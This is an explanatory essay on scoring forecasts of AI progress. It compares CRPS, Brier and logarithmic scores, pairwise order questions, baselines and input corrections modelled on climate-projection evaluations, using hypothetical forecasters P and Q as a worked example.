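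The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is for dates and levels. For a date, let *F*(*t*) be the probability that the milestone arrives by time *t*, and let *T* be the time when it does arrive. Then

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*t*) − 1{*t* ≥ *T*})² d*t*

where 1{*t* ≥ *T*} is 0 before the milestone arrives and 1 afterwards. At each moment, the expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the question "has it happened yet?", so the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible deadline.

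Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that a milestone will arrive in exactly two years and a 50% chance that it will arrive in exactly four, and it arrives after three. *F* is 0.5 from year 2 to year 4, so the gap is 0.5 in both the year before the arrival and the year after it. Squaring the gap gives 0.25 for each year, for a total score of half a year. A forecaster who had said "two years" would score one year, since the CRPS of a single date is the number of years by which it was wrong.

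The CRPS gives credit for being close, which can have odd results. If a rival had given even chances to three years and seven, the rival's score would have been 0.25 × 4, or one year. That is worse than the score of a forecaster who gave the true date no chance, even though the rival gave it a 50 per cent chance. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* takes examples like this as a reason to prefer the logarithmic score. Gneiting and Raftery think credit for near misses is often desirable, and for most uses of an AI forecast a miss of one year matters less than a miss of four.

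### P and Q on three dates

All three scores can be applied to forecasters P and Q. P had the milestones in the right order but expected each to take twice as long as it did. Q predicted the right waiting times but assigned them to the wrong milestones. Suppose a contest asks both of them whether each of the five milestones will arrive by a fixed date.

| Contest ends after | P's wrong answers | Q's wrong answers | Winner |
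|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 | 4 | P |
| 3 years | 2 | 2 | tie |
| 6 years | 2 | 0 | Q |

P and Q are certain of every answer, so the Brier score is the share they get wrong. The organiser therefore decides who wins by choosing the date. The logarithmic score doesn't help, because both get an infinite penalty after two years and again after three.

Asking the question every year removes the arbitrary date. By year 12, the last of P's predicted dates, P has given 16 wrong answers and Q has given 12. Dividing by the five milestones gives 3.2 and 2.4, which match their average errors in years because the CRPS adds up these yearly scores. Calculating the CRPS on the logarithm of the waiting time instead gives P an average of 1 doubling and Q an average of 1.27, so P scores better.

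We can't tell from these numbers whether a forecaster got the order or the pace wrong. After three years, P and Q both have a Brier score of 0.4. Both of P's errors are milestones that came sooner than P expected, while Q has one that came sooner and one that is overdue. The direction of the errors distinguishes a wrong pace from a wrong order, but squaring the errors discards it.

Calibration doesn't separate them either. Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, things they give a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. Someone who gives each a 1 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the candidates. The same goes for someone who gave every milestone in the 2016 researcher survey a 31 per cent chance.

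### A scorecard

Asking about the order and the pace of AI progress separately is the simplest way to find out which one a forecaster has wrong. A scorecard could have four parts.

| Part | What it rewards | How to game it | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that A comes before B | Knowing the order | Choose pairs whose order is obvious | Let someone else choose the pairs |
| Range of dates for each milestone, scored on log time | Knowing the pace and how uncertain it is | Rescale the dates afterwards | Score the original dates |
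| Range of levels on fixed dates | Knowing the current level and the growth rate | Choose a test that is nearly at its ceiling | Use a measure with room to rise |
| Concordance so far | Knowing the order, before every milestone has arrived | Add milestones that are decades away | Leave out pairs that everyone gets right |

Five milestones make ten pairs, and for each pair the forecaster gives a probability that one milestone will come before the other. If P and Q are both 80 per cent sure of their order on every pair, P's average Brier score is 0.04 and Q's is 0.40, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by saying 50 per cent every time. The pace doesn't affect these scores, because doubling every wait leaves the order unchanged.

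A pair is settled as soon as either milestone arrives. After two years, only two milestones have arrived, but seven of the ten pairs are settled. Grading only the settled pairs can be unfair, though. Suppose A will certainly arrive in year 5, while B has a 40 per cent chance of arriving in year 1 and will otherwise arrive in year 10. The true chance that B comes first is 40 per cent, but in year 2 the pair will be settled only if B did come first.

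Paleka and colleagues found the same flaw in tests of language models, which often use questions that already have answers. For example, a question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 could have an answer by 2025 only if that answer was no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. For pairs of milestones, the organiser can avoid this flaw by fixing the grading date in advance and asking which milestone will come first if at least one has arrived by then. The organiser also needs a rule for near ties, such as ignoring pairs whose milestones arrive within three months of each other.

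The forecaster gives a range of dates for each milestone, and the grader calculates the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) on the logarithm of the waiting time. Bosse and colleagues show that the CRPS stays proper after this change of scale, so forecasters still get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Splitting the log errors into their mean and variance shows how much of the penalty comes from an error in pace shared by all the milestones.

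A forecaster whose dates were all wrong may want to rescale them, as P could by halving every wait. Giving full credit for the rescaled forecast would be a mistake, because the best factor can be known only afterwards. Choosing the factor freely can make any forecast of a single milestone perfect, and with five milestones it still removes all the scale error for everyone, including people who were guessing.

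A fair test is to calculate the correction factor from the early milestones and apply it to forecasts of the later ones. After two years, two milestones have been reached, and P predicted waits twice as long as the actual ones for both. Halving P's remaining waits gives 3, 4 and 6 years, which are all correct. Q's predicted waits for the same two milestones were three times too long, but dividing its remaining waits by three makes them too short by factors of 9, 3 and 9, while the original forecasts were off by factors of 3, 1 and 3. P deserves credit for the corrected forecast from the date of the correction, and the original forecast should keep its score.

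**Levels.** Ajeya Cotra's forecast for METR's time horizon has a median of 24 hours and, on a log scale, is close to a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.84 doublings. Her CRPS, where lower is better, would be 0.20 doublings if the true figure were 24 hours and 0.62 if it were 48. A forecast of exactly 24 hours would score 0 and 1 respectively. Giving a range therefore makes the score slightly worse when the median is right, but improves it by more when the median is off by a doubling.

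If progress is steadily exponential, scoring a forecast by its predicted level or by its predicted date measures the same error. But a level forecast can be graded on any chosen day, without waiting for a milestone that may be decades away. One weakness of level forecasts is that companies can train models specifically for a well-known test.

Many forecasters give only dates, with no probabilities for which of two milestones will come first, and some milestones may not have been reached when the forecasts are scored. Medical statisticians have a similar problem when they compare predicted survival times and some patients are still alive. They use concordance, the share of pairs with a known order that the forecaster put in the right order. Guessing gives about 50 per cent. After two years, P has all seven pairs with a known order right and Q has two, or 29 per cent.

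Forecasters can raise their concordance considerably by adding easy milestones to the list. Suppose Q adds five that everybody knows are decades away. Once the original five have arrived, the additions contribute 25 easy pairs, and Q's concordance rises from 40 per cent to 83 per cent. Concordance also ignores confidence, so a forecaster who is barely sure of an order gets as much credit as one who is certain. Concordance is therefore a poor basis for a prize, though it is useful for describing old forecasts.

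### Many questions, one pace

A contest with a hundred questions about AI can still provide very little evidence of forecasters' skill. If AI as a whole moves faster than expected, most milestones arrive early, and everyone who predicted fast progress looks skilled.

Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events*, start from the extreme case. If all the events in a contest happen or fail together, the contest has only one event, however many questions it asks. If they come in blocks of five that always agree, a hundred questions are worth twenty. For less than perfect agreement, a standard formula gives the number of independent questions that would measure a forecaster's average score as precisely:

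*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of questions and *r* is the correlation between the scores on any two of them. If *r* is 0.5, ten questions count as 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred count as 1.98. The total stays below 2 however many questions are added.

On all four AI questions in the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave the actual outcome a higher probability than superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios of the experts' probability to the superforecasters' favours the experts by about 65 to 1. But the four outcomes were closer to one surprise than to four separate ones, so the typical ratio on a single question, about 3 to 1, is a better guide.

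A shared pace also means that honest forecasters seldom win. In an example from Frongillo and colleagues, every event has the same probability, which is equally likely to be 25 or 75 per cent. These two values could stand for slow and fast AI progress. An honest forecaster who doesn't know which it will be says 50 per cent for every event and gets a Brier score of 0.25. If progress is fast, an optimist who always says 75 per cent will score about 0.19 and a pessimist who always says 25 per cent about 0.44. If it is slow, their scores swap. The optimist and the pessimist each average 0.31 over the two cases, so the honest forecaster has the best average, but in each case one of the other two scores better.

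Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning instead of the chance that each was right. Even without such tactics, the top performer is probably lucky as well as skilled. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) concludes that winning is strong evidence of ability only if the better forecasters are not reliably close to the true probabilities. When many contestants are close to the truth, which of them wins depends on luck.

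Asking forecasters more questions about the same period helps little compared with testing them over more periods. Paleka and colleagues recommend using several periods that don't overlap, with new forecasts made before each. Someone who always bets on fast progress might win in 2026, when progress sped up, but would have to be right about the pace again in 2027 and 2028 to keep winning.

Pair questions avoid part of the problem because a change in the overall pace doesn't affect them, but a difference in pace between fields can affect many of them at once. Five milestones in mathematics and five in robotics make 25 pairs with one from each field, and a forecaster who correctly guesses that mathematics will move much faster could get nearly all of them right. The scorecard should therefore report pairs within a field separately from pairs across fields, and count the pairs across fields as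 only a few independent questions.

### Beating a straight line

A score means little without something to compare it with. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants in its 2022 tournament with two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts beat members of the public easily, but they did not beat either rule. The median of all participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

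The rules did well partly because many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The result doesn't show that assuming no change is a good way to predict AI, where the best scores had risen sharply. For AI benchmarks, extending the trend is a better test of forecasters than assuming no change, which is too easy to beat.

A common way to report the comparison is a skill score:

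skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score)

A skill score is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that only matches the baseline, and negative for one that does worse. The 2016 panel of AI researchers scored 0.16 against a baseline of always forecasting 50 per cent, and showed no measurable skill against a baseline of always forecasting 31 per cent.

Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when based on a proper score. The baseline's score depends on what happens, so dividing by it gives some outcomes more weight than others, and a forecaster can gain by reporting probabilities that differ from their actual beliefs. The gain shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows, but there may be few independent forecasts about AI. Subtracting the baseline's score from the forecaster's avoids this problem.

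The organiser also has to set the baseline in advance. METR's slowest published trend reaches a 167-hour horizon in May 2029, and its fastest reaches it in December 2026. A forecaster who predicted early 2028 would be expecting faster progress than the first trend and slower progress than the second. For pairs of milestones, a reasonable baseline is that AI will first achieve the task that takes people less time.

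### The right answer for the wrong inputs

A forecaster can understand how AI improves and still get the dates wrong because companies spend more or less than expected. Similarly, a climate model with perfect physics would still predict the wrong temperature if it assumed the wrong amount of carbon dioxide in the air (RealClimate, 2019).

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, therefore graded 17 old projections in two ways. They first compared predicted and observed warming over time, from each projection's publication until 2017 or the projection's end. Ten were consistent with the observations, meaning the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference included zero.

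They then corrected for the inputs. Greenhouse gases and other human influences change the balance between the energy the Earth receives and the energy it loses, and climate scientists call this change forcing. Hausfather and colleagues divided the warming by the change in forcing, for both the projections and the real world, and multiplied by the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide:

implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

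By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. This was a net gain of four, because five projections became consistent and one became inconsistent.

The best-known forecast that scores better after correcting for forcing is the middle scenario in a 1988 paper by James Hansen and colleagues. It overestimated warming by about 54 per cent, but forcing in the scenario also grew 27 per cent faster than it did in reality. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves an overestimate of about 21 per cent, which is within the uncertainty. The correction raised the scenario's skill against a forecast of no change from 0.48 to 0.79.

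The projection that lost its place, published by J. Murray Mitchell in 1970, predicted the temperature very well, with a skill of 0.91, because two errors cancelled out. It assumed that the atmosphere responds to forcing at once, which made the warming too strong, and it left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak. After the correction, its skill was 0.41. The average skill across all the projections was 0.69 both before and after the correction, so the correction does not simply raise forecasters' scores.

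The method assumes that warming is roughly proportional to forcing, which isn't true if forcing changes abruptly. Hansen's low scenario assumed almost constant forcing after 2000, and it was inconsistent with observations on both tests even though it came from the same model as his other two scenarios.

Economists similarly rerun old forecasts with the actual energy prices, interest rates and other inputs, as Abiry, Hurley and colleagues (2026) describe for the Bank of England in *Learning from forecast errors*. The Bank's August 2021 forecast for inflation in late 2022 was 8.2 percentage points too low. In its main model, errors in the inputs explain 5.7 of those points, leaving 2.5 for other causes, including faults in the model. Abiry and colleagues caution that another model could attribute the error differently. Fixing the inputs also removes feedback, such as the way interest rates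 respond to inflation.

To do this for AI, forecasters would have to publish the formula that turns inputs into capabilities as well as the resulting dates, as Bio Anchors did. In Scott Alexander's rough calculation, correcting the growth rates in Bio Anchors moved its forecast for human-level AI from 2042 to 2032. Correcting only the growth in training compute, and keeping Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, gives about 2038. Wrong inputs of the kind climate scientists correct for therefore account for about four of the ten years.

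The hardest decision is whether to correct for algorithmic progress. Researchers usually estimate it from how much models have improved beyond what their compute would explain. Using that estimate to correct a forecast of capabilities would be circular, since any error in the forecast could count as unexpected algorithmic progress. Compute and spending are safer to correct for because researchers can measure them separately from capabilities, but companies often keep them secret, as Costa's audit showed.

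Investment also responds to capabilities. If a model turns out better than expected, companies buy more chips, so a forecaster who underestimated the model would have part of the error excused as an investment surprise. Forecasters could avoid some of this problem by giving separate forecasts in advance for several levels of spending, which would also help governments decide what to do. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how timelines would change under different investment scenarios, and want influential compute models to be tested the way climate models are.

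A corrected score should appear next to the uncorrected one, because anyone who relied on the original date still had the wrong date.

### One number

Contest organisers and anyone deciding whose forecast to trust most need a single score. If a scorecard has four parts, nearly every forecaster can claim success on one of them, which publishing a single scoring rule in advance prevents.

ForecastBench, a test of how well language models predict events, can compare forecasters who answered different questions. It adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the question, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* explains, so a bad forecast is penalized less on a hard question than on an easy one. For some questions, it estimates difficulty from how well prediction markets did. This is sensible for ranking forecasters, but in AI it could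 hide a shared mistake. If everyone underestimates the pace of progress, the questions they all miss will look hard, and the adjustment will reduce the penalty for missing them.

Combining the parts of a scorecard also requires weights, which can decide the winner. Suppose the overall score is the average error in years plus *w* times the Brier score on pairs. P gets 3.2 + 0.04*w* and Q gets 2.4 + 0.40*w*, so P wins only if *w* is above about 2.2. The right value of *w* depends on how much harm a wrong order does compared with a wrong date, so no statistical argument can determine it.

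The logarithmic score offers a way around this. If a forecaster gives probabilities for whole sequences of dates, the probability of what happened is the probability of the order multiplied by the probability of the timing given that order. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

total penalty = −log₂ P(order) − log₂ P(timing, given the order)

Suppose one forecaster gave the actual order a 60 per cent chance and the actual timing, given that order, a 5 per cent chance. Another gave the order 10 per cent and the timing 30 per cent. Both gave the whole outcome a 3 per cent chance, so both receive a penalty of 5.1 bits. But the first lost 0.7 bits on order and 4.3 on timing, while the second lost 3.3 on order and 1.7 on timing. The probabilities themselves determine how much order and timing each contribute to the total, which is still a proper score.

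Few people could write such a forecast by hand. Five milestones that could each arrive in any of ten years have 100,000 possible combinations, and a forecaster who gives zero probability to the one that happens receives an infinite penalty. Forecasters who use simulations, as the AI Futures Project does, could count how many of their runs have each order and how many of those have roughly the right dates. The timing part would still mix the overall pace with the spacing between milestones. A contest that ended early would also have to score the sequence up to that date.
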